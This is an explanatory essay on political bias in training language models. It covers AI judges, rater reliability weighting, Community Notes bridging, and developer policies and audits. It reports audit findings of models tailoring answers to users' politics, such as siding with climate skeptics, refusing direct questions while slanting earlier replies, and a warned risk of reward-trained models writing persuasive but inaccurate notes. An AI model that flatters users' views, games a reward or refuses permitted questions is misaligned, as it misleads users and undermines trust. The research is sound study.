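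AI judges may also rely too heavily on simple cues. Chatterjee (2026), in *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, compared how experts and language models classified 9,830 news articles as left, center or right. Both tended to see articles more positive about Donald Trump as further right, but the effect was about two to three times as large for models without special training. An AI judge might therefore mark down an accurate sentence as slanted because it is favorable to one side. Training GPT-4o-mini on the experts' labels brought the effect close to the human level, so developers may be able to reduce this error.

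Newer models don't always show a clear bias. In *Poli-Bias* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 compared pairs of answers about international conflicts. Hiding the countries' names changed its scores only slightly, and its scores agreed reasonably well with those of two people who checked 50 pairs. This is evidence against a simple preference for certain countries, but the test didn't cover American party politics.

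Phan and colleagues used AI judges during training. For prompts such as "Tell me about Nancy Pelosi", Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote one answer with a subtle left-wing slant and one with a subtle right-wing slant. It then scored answers from the model being trained on a scale between the two, and answers in the middle earned the highest reward. A second judging task covered prompts that asked how good or bad something was, and it rewarded direct and useful answers. This prevented the model from appearing fair by refusing to answer anyone.

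After training on about 1,000 prompts, the model treated matching left-wing and right-wing topics more alike. Its score for balanced language rose from 21% to 62% when GPT-5.5 graded it and from 21% to 45% when DeepSeek V4 Pro did. AI judges can evidently reduce slant, as measured by other AI judges. However, Phan's team acknowledges that if Gemini's examples were lopsided, the model would learn a lopsided idea of balance. Aiming for a midpoint also makes sense for tone but not for factual claims, where one side may be wrong.

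### Can AI judges predict when people will disagree?

*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) compared three language models' judgments with those of human annotators on whether texts were toxic, offensive or polite. The models agreed with individual annotators less often when the annotators disagreed more among themselves. Disagreement among annotators was a far better predictor of whether a model matched an annotator than the annotator's gender, race or education. The study didn't test political party.

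Some of the decline is unavoidable. A judge that picks the majority label agrees with 90% of people when they split 90:10, but with only half when they split 50:50, whichever label it picks. Lower agreement on divided items therefore doesn't prove that the model judged them badly.

An AI judge could estimate what share of people would choose each label instead of picking one. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested this on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers. They compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models, which had been trained on problems with a single checkable answer, such as those in mathematics.

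On items that strongly divided people, the reasoning models' estimates were closer to the real split than the chat models' estimates in only 18% of 50 matched comparisons. Reasoning itself may not be the problem, because asking ordinary chat models to reason step by step usually helped. In a small sample of cases where the two kinds of model gave different predictions, the reasoning models' predictions mostly relied on everyone applying the instructions in the same way, while the chat models' predictions took account of people's different backgrounds.

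Neither kind of model did well on chatbot preferences. On the divided pairs, the minority's share was always between a third and a half, so a model that answered "50%" every time would have been off by at most 17 points. The best language model was off by 18 points on average, although the models weren't told that the researchers had selected the pairs for disagreement. On a random sample of pairs, the best correlation between predicted and actual disagreement was 0.23. Two small models trained on people's labels did better at predicting disagreement about emotions, but their correlations on chatbot preferences were close to zero.

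## Should a rater's vote count differently on different topics?

A rater's vote should count differently on different topics when the questions are factual. A rater who is right 80% of the time on neutral subjects and 55% of the time on contested ones should get about a seventh as much weight on the contested ones. But a developer can reliably measure that drop only with contested test questions whose answers it knows, because methods that estimate accuracy from agreement can give raters high scores just for sharing the majority's politics. Accuracy is undefined on questions of value, so there a developer can instead choose a population for the raters to represent, or look for answers that opposing camps both like.

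### What one vote is worth

Suppose one of two answers is correct, each is equally likely to be, and raters make independent errors. When a rater with accuracy p picks answer A, the odds that A is correct rise by a factor of p / (1 − p). Factors multiply, so their logarithms add, and the ideal weight for a vote is:

weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

A rater who is right 80% of the time has a weight of 1.39, one who is right 55% of the time has a weight of 0.20, and one who tosses a coin has a weight of 0. Suppose a rater is right 80% of the time on neutral questions but only 55% of the time on contested facts. If a developer tests the rater on neutral questions and uses the resulting weight everywhere, the rater's votes on contested facts will get about seven times the weight they should.

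That makes the labels look too certain. If three such raters agree, a weight of 1.39 each implies a 98% chance that they are right, while the correct weight of 0.20 implies 65%. The wrong answer can also win if some raters' accuracy falls more than others'. For example, a second rater who is right 70% of the time on both kinds of question should have a weight of 0.85. This rater scores below the first on neutral test questions, but their vote should count four times as much on contested facts.

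Even a separate accuracy figure for contested facts hides partisan bias. Suppose the 55% is an average of 70% when the truth suits the rater's side and 40% when it doesn't. A vote for the rater's own side then has a weight of ln(0.70/0.60), or 0.15, and a vote for the other side has a weight of ln(0.40/0.30), or 0.29. The vote for the other side counts nearly twice as much because this rater is less likely to cast one wrongly.

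### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Most preference pairs have no known correct answer. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates raters' error rates and the correct labels together:

1. Take the majority's choice as a first guess at each correct label.
2. Compare each rater's labels with these guesses to estimate how often the rater makes each kind of error.
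3. Estimate the correct labels again, giving more weight to raters who seem to make fewer errors.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

This works because accurate raters agree with each other more than inaccurate ones do. Suppose three raters judge the same large set of pairs. The first and second agree on 74% of them, the first and third on 58%, and the second and third on 56%. If their errors are independent and equally common in both directions, accuracies of 90%, 80% and 60% would produce these figures.

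However, accuracies of 10%, 20% and 40% would produce the same agreement rates. Agreement alone can't show whether a group is mostly right or mostly wrong. The method reaches the first solution because it starts by treating the majority's answers as correct.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied the method to MultiPref and HelpSteer2, both of which have several raters per pair. They let the correct label be A, B or a tie, and left out pairs classified as ties. The share of ties rose from about 12% under simple voting to 29% in MultiPref and 32% in HelpSteer2. They also gave less weight to pairs on which reliable raters disagreed.

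The researchers then trained two language models on each dataset with three training methods. Scores on tests of chatbot quality were higher than with simple voting in 32 of 36 comparisons. In a typical case, the win rate of a version of Meta's Llama 3 on Arena-Hard, a test made of difficult user requests, rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. A much simpler method, leaving out the pairs that raters had marked with the least confidence, raised it to 45.2%, about half as large a gain.

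These results don't show that reliability depends on the topic. Huang and colleagues gave each rater one score for all subjects, and their tests weren't about politics. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so the researchers treated all labels in the same position in the data as one person's.

### Estimating accuracy topic by topic

No published study seems to estimate each rater's accuracy separately on contested and neutral preference pairs. Ghafouri's team measured how consistent raters were within each theme, but not how accurate they were. Sun and colleagues let a rater's accuracy depend on how far apart the two answers are in quality, which accounts for how difficult a pair is but not whether it is political.

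Raters agree more on some topics than on others. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes 5,651 pairs of research reports, with each pair labelled by three experts. Agreement (kappa) was 0.50 on law and regulation, 0.48 on science and technology, 0.37 on daily life and 0.35 on the arts. If we treat every disagreement as an independent error, and assume that the first report in a pair won about as often as the second, these figures imply that raters were 85% accurate on law and 79% accurate on the arts. A vote on the arts would then be worth about three-quarters of a vote on law.

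That is much less than a sevenfold difference, and some of the disagreement about the arts probably reflected taste rather than error. The figures also describe the experts only as a group. If every rater's accuracy falls equally, the same answer still wins, and the developer should only be less confident in it. To decide whose vote should count for less, the developer needs a separate estimate of each rater's accuracy.

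Such estimates need a lot of data. Huang's team found that most of the raters with very low reliability scores had labelled few pairs, and dividing those labels by topic would leave even fewer for each estimate. Testing raters would also take many questions per topic, because a rater whose true accuracy is 55% will get at least 14 of 20 right about one time in eight.

A common remedy is to pull each rater's score toward the group's average on that topic. Suppose the average is 55%, and the developer adds 20 imaginary questions to each rater's record, 11 of them answered correctly. A rater who answers 16 of 20 real questions correctly then gets an estimate of 27/40, or 67.5%, and a weight of 0.73 instead of 1.39. The correct answer should favor each party on half of the questions, so that partisans can't score well by picking the answers that favor their side.

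### When the majority shares a party

Without test questions, Dawid-Skene can fail badly on contested facts. Suppose seven raters belong to one party and three to the other, every rater always picks the answer that favors their own party, and the correct answer favors each party half the time. Every rater is then right half the time. But the method would estimate that the seven are always right and the three are always wrong, so it would count the three's votes as evidence for the opposite answer.

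Mixing in neutral questions makes the problem harder to see but doesn't solve it. If 90% of the pairs are neutral and everyone is right on 80% of those, the seven raters would appear about 82% accurate and the three about 72%. Each of the three would then have over a third less influence than each of the seven, even on neutral topics like cooking.

*Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) reports a related problem in real Community Notes data. A standard statistical technique gives more weight to raters whose ratings a model can predict well. When Goyal and colleagues tried it, the most politically extreme raters received the most weight, because a committed partisan's ratings are easy to predict.

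### Weighting groups to match a population

On a value question, a developer may want the labels to represent a population. Pollsters do this by weighting groups:

weight for a group = its share of the population / its share of the raters

Suppose 80 of 100 raters are Democrats and 20 are Republicans, but the target population is evenly split. Each Democrat's vote gets a weight of 0.625 and each Republican's gets 2.5. If 90% of the Democrats and 10% of the Republicans prefer answer A, weighting lowers A's share of the vote from 74% to 50%.

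Weighting makes the result less precise, because it depends heavily on the 20 Republicans. By the usual formula, the 100 weighted raters give about as much precision as 64 unweighted ones. *Birdwatch*, the paper in which Twitter introduced the Community Notes formula, describes a survey that trimmed extreme weights for this reason. Weighting also assumes that the 20 Republicans resemble other Republicans, but people who rate chatbot answers for a living may not.

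This method doesn't make anyone more accurate. If most of the population is wrong about a fact, perfectly weighted labels will be wrong too.

High agreement among raters does not show that they represent anyone else. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) describes how UCLA researchers wrote detailed rules for classifying violence on television so that their raters would agree. The raters did agree, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done.

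### Rewarding agreement across camps

Community Notes instead uses bridging, which favors content that wins approval from groups that usually disagree. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), a study of Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, calls this "diverse approval". The Community Notes formula separates a note's helpfulness from the overall average rating, the rater's generosity and the match between the rater's viewpoint and the note's, then scores the note on helpfulness alone.

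In this example, ratings run from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), the overall average is 0.3, and all raters are equally generous.

| | Note X | Note Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings from the left | 90, averaging 1.0 | 50, averaging 0.8 |
| Ratings from the right | 10, averaging 0.2 | 50, averaging 0.8 |
| Simple average | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Average of the two camps | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Helpfulness score | 0.30 | 0.50 |

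Note X has the higher simple average only because more of its raters were on the left. The formula attributes the gap between the camps to viewpoint, which leaves X with a score of 0.30. The basic version of the rule requires at least 0.40, so the platform would display only Y. The real calculation is stricter because it also penalizes large values, with a penalty five times as large on helpfulness as on viewpoint. It therefore attributes as much as possible to viewpoint before crediting a note with helpfulness.

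In one survey of Twitter users, notes chosen this way did better than notes that at least 84% of raters had called helpful. Democrats found them about 3 percentage points more helpful, and Republicans about 10 points. People who saw them were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for the notes chosen by vote. These figures may be too favorable, because Twitter used the same survey to choose among several formulas. In a later survey, which included notes that scored slightly too low for display, the reduction was 26%.

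We can adapt the formula to preference pairs:

log-odds of preferring A = quality of A − quality of B + rater's position × (position of A − position of B)

The rater's generosity drops out because it affects both answers equally. The developer would then train the language model on quality alone.

The formula also treats all raters as equally good judges of quality. Goyal and colleagues changed this by multiplying each note's helpfulness by a number for each rater. This number measures how closely the rater's judgments follow the notes' estimated quality after the model removes the effect of viewpoint, so predictable partisans gain no influence from it. On 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election, the new version needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to match the original's accuracy on heavily rated notes. Accuracy here means closeness to the estimate from a larger set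 of ratings, not to the truth. The new version still gives each rater a single number for all topics.

### Community Notes ratings in AI training

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed using the formula to train language models. A reward model would predict how different kinds of users would rate a note. The formula would turn those predictions into a helpfulness score, which would serve as the reward. They called this "reinforcement learning from community feedback".

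X has trained a version of its Grok model on Community Notes data, including this kind of feedback, to write notes that people will find helpful. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes this model, CN Grok, and a second customized model that predicts whether a draft will earn "helpful" status and rejects weak ones. In June 2026, the system wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those the platform displayed. These figures come from the company's own team. They don't show how much the training helped, because they also reflect steps that select promising posts and delete notes that raters dislike.

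Ratings from opposing camps can also be used to evaluate a model. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, had a language model write 1,614 notes on X and compared them with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, the AI notes scored 0.098 higher than the human ones among politically neutral raters, 0.095 higher among left-leaning raters, and only about 0.012 higher among right-leaning raters. An overall average would have hidden this difference between the groups.

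### Bland answers, missing divides and unwelcome truths

Li and colleagues warn that a model trained only to maximize this score could settle on a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style. It might also learn to write persuasive but inaccurate notes, since raters can find a false note helpful. They suggest also rewarding notes with a new style or approach, though that wouldn't make them more accurate.

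The formula corrects only for the division it finds. Andreou and Sirivianos found a second division among raters, which may reflect trust in institutions. Adding it to the model reduced the error in predicting ratings the model wasn't trained on by 6%, while adding a third division reduced it by only 0.3%. Goyal and colleagues defend using a single division, partly because one division explains over 83% of the variation in votes in the US Congress and extra ones may pick up noise. Andreou and Sirivianos's test is stronger evidence about Community Notes, because it uses the program's own raters.

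Designers who modeled the second division would still have to decide how to use it. They could require agreement across both divisions, which would make the rule stricter, or accept agreement across either, which would make it looser.

Raters of chatbot answers disagree most often about length and detail, so the main division in ordinary preference data might not be political. The formula could then favor answers that please both people who like long answers and people who like short ones. To avoid this, a developer would need to fit the formula to political prompts separately or give it information about the raters' politics.

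The most serious objection is that the formula doesn't take into account whether a note is true. If Note X in the example above is true, and the right dislikes it for that reason, the formula still withholds it. It would also pass a false note that both camps liked.

Twitter accepted that risk because it considered showing a bad note worse than missing a good one. When the formula withholds a true note, the post appears without it. But a reward model has to score every answer, and a low score for a true but divisive answer pushes the language model toward another answer, perhaps a vague one that both camps tolerate. A vague answer may be acceptable on the death penalty, but not on who won the 2020 election.

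### Who chooses the population?

The choice of population can determine what a model says. In the weighting example, answer A gets 50% of the vote when the population is evenly split between the parties. If the developer instead chose to represent its own users, and 65% of them were Democrats, A would get 62%. If beta, the setting that limits how far training can move the model, were 0.1, a model that gave both answers equally often before training would give A about 99% of the time afterward.

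Kraus and Kroll argue that labels should represent the people who will need to agree with the model's decisions. For a chatbot, that could mean its current users, everyone its answers affect, or the citizens of each country where it operates. The survey in *Birdwatch* represented Twitter users, not Americans in general. This made sense for testing notes on Twitter, but if a company's customers lean one way politically, labels that represent them would build that lean into its model. Statistics can't settle which population is right, but publishing the chosen population and the weights would at least let outsiders check how much the choice matters.

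### May a developer ask about raters' politics?

Weighting by party requires knowing each rater's party. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation allows organizations to use data on political opinions only under listed exceptions, such as explicit consent. Raters who depend on the developer for work may not feel free to refuse consent.

Researchers do collect this information with safeguards. Twitter's survey made the party question optional, and only a small group could access the data. Juncosa and colleagues gave participants an information sheet about the study's purpose and risks before asking them to place themselves on a nine-point scale. These people were survey respondents, though, not workers whose future assignments might depend on their answers. Raters who think their party affects how much work they get also have a reason to lie about it.

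*Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) points out that the Community Notes formula doesn't need to ask raters about their politics, because it learns their viewpoints from votes alone. But this doesn't protect raters' privacy. X publishes the ratings under participant IDs, and Andreou and Sirivianos used them to estimate the positions of 1.07 million raters in about three hours on a single graphics processor. A developer that held its raters' names could infer their politics from their preference labels in the same way, without asking them.

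## When should a preference label be left out or replaced by a written rule?

A developer should leave out a preference label that is probably noise, and replace it if something better is available, such as a checked source for a factual question or a published rule for a dispute about values. Leaving out political labels without replacing them doesn't make a model neutral, because the model will still answer political prompts based on what it learned in the rest of its training. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules on political questions, but they disclose little about how they use raters' labels on those questions.

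### Dropping, replacing and declining

A developer with unreliable labels about abortion has three options, which have different effects on the finished model.

| Option | What the developer does | What the model does when someone asks about abortion |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the labels | Removes those preference pairs from training | Answers by extending what it learned from other prompts |
| Replace the labels | Scores answers against a source or a written rule | Answers in the way the source or rule favors |
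| Train the model to decline | Rewards refusals | Refuses, if it recognizes the topic |

A developer who trains a model to decline a question has judged that refusing is better than answering, and needs examples or labels that reward refusals. A developer who wants a model to stay out of the abortion debate, but only deletes the abortion labels, could end up with a model that argues for one side.

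Dropping works best for labels that carry little information, such as those from raters who say they don't know a party's position. Dropping every pair on which raters disagree is riskier. Suppose 90% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans prefer answer A, and the developer keeps only pairs on which at least 70% of raters agree. A balanced panel would split 50:50, so the developer would drop the pair. But if 80% of the panel were Democrats, 74% of raters would prefer A and the developer would keep the pair. The filter therefore removes political disputes only when the panel is balanced.

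### Why missing labels don't make a model neutral

A reward model scores any answer, including answers on subjects absent from its training data. Suppose labels on health and travel teach it to add 0.5 to the score of answers that cite studies. If essays for stricter gun laws happen to cite more studies than essays against them, the essays for stricter laws will get the bonus too, even though no rater judged an answer about guns. With beta at 0.1, as in the earlier examples, a model that wrote both kinds of essay equally often before training would afterward write the kind favoring stricter laws 99% of the time.

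This is a made-up case, but reward models trained on truthfulness data, with the political items removed, did lean left in Fulay's experiments.

The developer could also keep political prompts out of the last step of RLHF. But the same model answers all prompts, so training on other subjects can still shift its political answers. Even if those answers didn't shift, the model would keep whatever political lean it had before that step.

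### What can take a label's place

On a contested fact, the developer can check an answer's claims against reliable sources and reward the answers that get them right. On a contested value there is nothing to check, but the developer can write down how a good answer should treat the dispute. Anthropic described one way to train on written principles in 2022, under the name Constitutional AI. After a first stage in which the model criticizes and rewrites its own answers, the method works like this:

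1. The model writes two answers to a prompt.
2. A language model reads a written principle and picks the answer that fits it better.
3. The developer trains a reward model on those choices.

Constitutional AI still uses preference pairs, but a model applying a written rule labels them instead of a human rater. In the original version, Anthropic used the model's labels only for harmlessness and kept human labels for helpfulness, so raters' politics could still have affected the trained model through their views of what was helpful.

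Timoneda (2026) points out in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* that developers can also act after training. They can add standing instructions on political questions, block some requests before they reach the model, or change an answer before the user sees it. These measures are quick to change, but standing instructions often fail on prompts with coded language or an implied slant.

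A person or a model still has to apply each rule. The small models that labelled anti-abortion tweets as neutral would probably also misapply a rule that rewards neutral answers.

### Can any rule make a model neutral?

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no rule can make an AI politically neutral. Neutrality rests on values, such as tolerance, that some people reject. The middle of the political spectrum isn't neutral either, because moderate views are political views. Saying nothing favors whichever side is already stronger. Nobody could confirm that a developer had succeeded, since the effects of an answer are uncertain and outsiders can't see the developer's intentions. Training data and raters also have biases, and a model that is neutral on average can still give a slanted answer in a particular conversation.

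These arguments count against trying to be neutral in every sense at once, but they don't rule out narrower goals that researchers can test, such as giving liberals and conservatives the same answer to the same question. Fisher and colleagues accept this. They borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and describe eight ways to approximate it.

| Technique | What users get | Main cost |
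|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No answer | They lose useful information |
| Avoidance | A related reply that doesn't answer the question | It can confuse them or hint at a view |
| Reasonable pluralism | All reasonable views | Someone has to decide which views are reasonable |
| Output transparency | A slanted answer with a warning | The slant can still influence them |
| Uniform neutrality | The same answer whoever asks | No tailoring to their needs |
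| Reflective neutrality | An answer that mirrors their politics | It may reinforce their biases |
| System transparency | A published account of the model's leanings | The leanings remain |
| Neutrality through diversity | A choice of models with different leanings | Contradictory answers, and perhaps unsafe models |

Some of these conflict. Uniform neutrality requires that

M(x | K) ≈ M(x | L)

where M(x | K) is the model's response to prompt x when it has information K about the user, and L is different information. Reflective neutrality requires the response to change with the user's politics, which most researchers would call sycophancy. A developer who promises to approximate neutrality therefore has to name the technique before anyone can check the promise.

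Balance can also mislead if a model presents a weak position as if it were as credible as a strong one. Fisher and colleagues warn against this "both-sidesism". They asked several models questions based on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and wanted direct answers. GPT-4o answered directly 64.6% of the time, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints 68.8% of the time. Some of those balanced answers may have been reasonable, because the Declaration includes rights to housing and medical care, which divide Americans. GPT-4o also classified the answers, including its own, and human checks of a small sample showed only 75% agreement.

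The natural fix is to present several views on values and state settled facts plainly, but the difficulty is then deciding which facts are settled. Fisher and colleagues list "Is climate change caused by human activity?" among the questions that would be hard to sort with a fixed decision tree, because people may interpret the tree's questions differently.

Refusing has political effects too. A chatbot that avoids anything political might not tell members of a minority what their rights are, and one that refuses more often on one side's topics is slanted even if each refusal is polite. Developers can reduce the harm by letting the model answer factual questions, such as where to vote. GPT-4o answered 88.6% of voting questions directly in the same test, so a model can be cautious about opinions and still help people vote.

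### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI announced the current version of its public rules, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, a model may take a side when someone asks it to but should otherwise approach questions objectively. It also shouldn't tell people what they seem to want to hear. *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (林, 2026) reports that users and developers can request a particular viewpoint, but the model shouldn't adopt one by guessing what they prefer.

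Much of this was already in the February 2025 version, which had rules about taking an objective point of view and treating no topic as off limits, within safety limits (Mowshowitz, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*). Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the new version in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and finds it similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. Political prompts produce many difficult cases, and his main new complaint is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in such cases.

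In January 2026, Anthropic published its current rules for Claude, which it calls a constitution. Under these rules, Claude should treat people across the political spectrum fairly, be accurate about politically sensitive facts, and present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. It should generally not volunteer opinions on heated issues, and it may decline to give one when asked. OpenAI's default is more permissive when a user asks for an opinion.

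Neither document describes how the company uses raters on political prompts, including how many such prompts they judge, what their politics are, or whether the company drops, weights or overrides their labels. Timoneda notes that developers disclose only part of the process, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a model's political habit came from labels, a written rule or a filter. OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec, so the rules are a poor guide to what the models currently do.

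### How the companies test for bias

For *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI wrote roughly 500 prompts covering 100 topics from five political slants. A language model graded the answers for faults such as stating political opinions as the chatbot's own, amplifying the user's emotional language, and covering only one side. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than earlier ones, and that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in real use showed signs of political bias.

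The second figure, 0.01% of all answers, sounds better than it is because most chats have nothing to do with politics. If 3.5% of answers are political, in line with one estimate for real chatbot conversations, it equals about 0.3% of the political answers, which is still low. But according to the article *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, OpenAI never defines "bias", and its test mainly measures how the chatbot behaves. A model could do well on such a test and still get contested facts wrong.

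*Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts that request the same thing from opposite sides, such as essays for and against a policy. A language model judges whether the two answers are equally helpful. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed on 94% of pairs, compared with 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for xAI's Grok 4, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. Differences of a few points between the leaders mean little when a language model is the judge. Equal help for both sides is a better goal for essays about carbon taxes than for essays about whether the climate is warming.

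Both companies tested answers to single prompts, so neither test would show whether a model answers people differently once their politics become clear over several messages.

### Who gets an answer, and what it says

Timoneda's audit tested this in 7,500 scripted conversations with six models. In each, a user chatted about a topic, asked a direct question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and then pressed twice for a straight answer. In most cases, the user revealed a randomly assigned view before asking the question. Two language models recorded separately whether each reply took a position and what it was. A reply that described both sides without endorsing either counted as a refusal.

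The table gives the results for abortion. Scores range from 0 (banning abortion without exception) to 10 (allowing it without exception). The last column covers only the replies that took a position.

| Model | Refused | Average position, from lowest to highest user group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 to 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 to 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 to 8.35 |
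| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 to 4.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Moderate overall |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | None |

An average that counts refusals as 5 would hide most of this. Suppose a model refuses 90% of the time and otherwise answers 0 to conservatives and 10 to liberals. Its averages would be 4.5 for conservatives and 5.5 for liberals, so it would look almost perfectly balanced.

Claude took a position in 35% of its replies to strongly conservative users and in about 3% of its replies to everyone else. GPT-5.5 took a position with nearly everyone but gave more liberal answers to liberals. Its position was 6.79, left of center, when it knew nothing about the user, so it moved by roughly similar amounts toward each side. The October Spec tells models not to guess which view a user wants, but the audit took place in July, so the results can't show whether the new wording helped.

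Models that refused to answer had sometimes already given slanted replies earlier in the conversation. By the user's last statement before the question, DeepSeek's replies averaged 2.92 for strongly conservative users and 6.91 for strongly liberal ones. Timoneda hadn't planned this analysis, but it suggests that training a model to refuse direct questions can leave the rest of the conversation slanted.

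On climate change, four of the six models gave strong skeptics and strong believers nearly identical answers that matched the scientific consensus. Gemma refused skeptics about half the time. Grok averaged 9.64 out of 10 for users who had revealed nothing, but 6.78 for strong skeptics, and about a quarter of its replies to skeptics took their side outright. On trivial questions, such as pineapple on pizza, all six models moved toward the user's opinion, so the models that resisted on climate change were able to adapt.

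Some of the estimates are uncertain. Claude took a position on abortion in only 65 scored replies, too few to show how its stance changes with the user. The two judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, were also among the models tested, though the main results held with either judge alone. A human coder's scores correlated with theirs at 0.74. Timoneda accessed the commercial models through their APIs, so the consumer apps may behave differently.

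The audit also can't show what caused any of these patterns. Gemma's refusals to discuss abortion could come from a written rule, from raters who preferred them, or from both.

### What the US government asks of the models it buys

In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which told federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be nonpartisan and not manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It also bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgments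 or can readily see them.

The order applies only to federal purchases. It directed the White House budget office to let suppliers comply by disclosing material such as their standing instructions, specifications and test results. In December 2025 the office told agencies to put the principles into their contracts and to request documents such as a summary of how the model works and an acceptable use policy.

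This approach favors developers with written rules, because a company can hand over a rulebook far more easily than it can explain the combined effect of a million preference labels. Because the second principle includes the word "intentionally," a political lean that a reward model picked up by accident from cooking prompts might not break it, although an inaccurate answer could still break the first.

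### Whose politics are in the rules?

A written rule can replace the raters' political bias with that of the people who wrote it. All the examples of ideological distortion in the executive order, for instance, come from the left. A company's staff could write a rule biased in the other direction without noticing. A biased rule may also do more damage than a biased rater, because a judge applies the rule to every prompt, while the quirks of individual raters partly cancel out.

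The main reply is that outsiders can read a published rule and object to it, which they can't do with private labels. Developers can also involve more people in writing the rules. OpenAI collected views from over 1,000 people worldwide, turned them into proposed guidelines and, after internal reviews, changed parts of its Model Spec. This is an improvement, but a group that size spread around the world includes few people from any one country, and OpenAI still decided which changes to make.

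I think publication is worth more than the consultation, as long as someone outside the company also tests the model. A fair rule is little use if the judge misapplies it, and an audit like Timoneda's can detect the misapplication even when the company reveals nothing about its training.

### One prompt with two parts

Suppose a user asks, "Are people causing climate change, and should the government tax carbon?" The first part has a settled answer, but the second depends partly on value judgments, such as how much people today should pay to protect people in the future.

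An ordinary preference label records one choice that covers both the facts and the policy in an answer. A rater who dislikes carbon taxes might reject an answer that states the climate science correctly and argues for a tax, and prefer one that treats both the science and the tax as open questions. The label doesn't record that the tax was the reason, so the reward model may learn to favor doubt about the science. Dropping the pair would prevent that, but the model's answers to such questions would then depend on what it had learned from other prompts.

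The developer could instead follow Coyne's advice and score the parts separately. An answer would get one point for saying that people are causing climate change and another for setting out the main arguments for and against a tax without choosing between them.

| Answer | Fact | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the science and argues for a tax | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| States the science and gives both sides on the tax | 1 | 1 | 2 |
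| Treats both parts as open debates | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Declines to answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second answer scores highest, and the first and third tie. If the developer doubled the points for the fact, the first would beat the third 2 to 1. The choice of weights is also a judgment, and the developer should publish it.

For the part of a question that depends on values, a politically balanced panel could judge whether an answer presents each side's arguments in a form that side's supporters would accept. This is a narrower question than which answer the panel prefers. Factual claims within those arguments, such as how far a tax would cut emissions, would need checking against research, and the answer should state where the research is uncertain.

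The rule for the value part should also depend on the request. If the user asks for a speech in favor of a carbon tax, the model should argue for one without changing what it says about the science. To check the result, the developer could ask the trained model the original question after a conversation with a climate skeptic and again after one with a believer. The tax arguments might reasonably address different worries, but the model should give the same answer about what is causing climate change.
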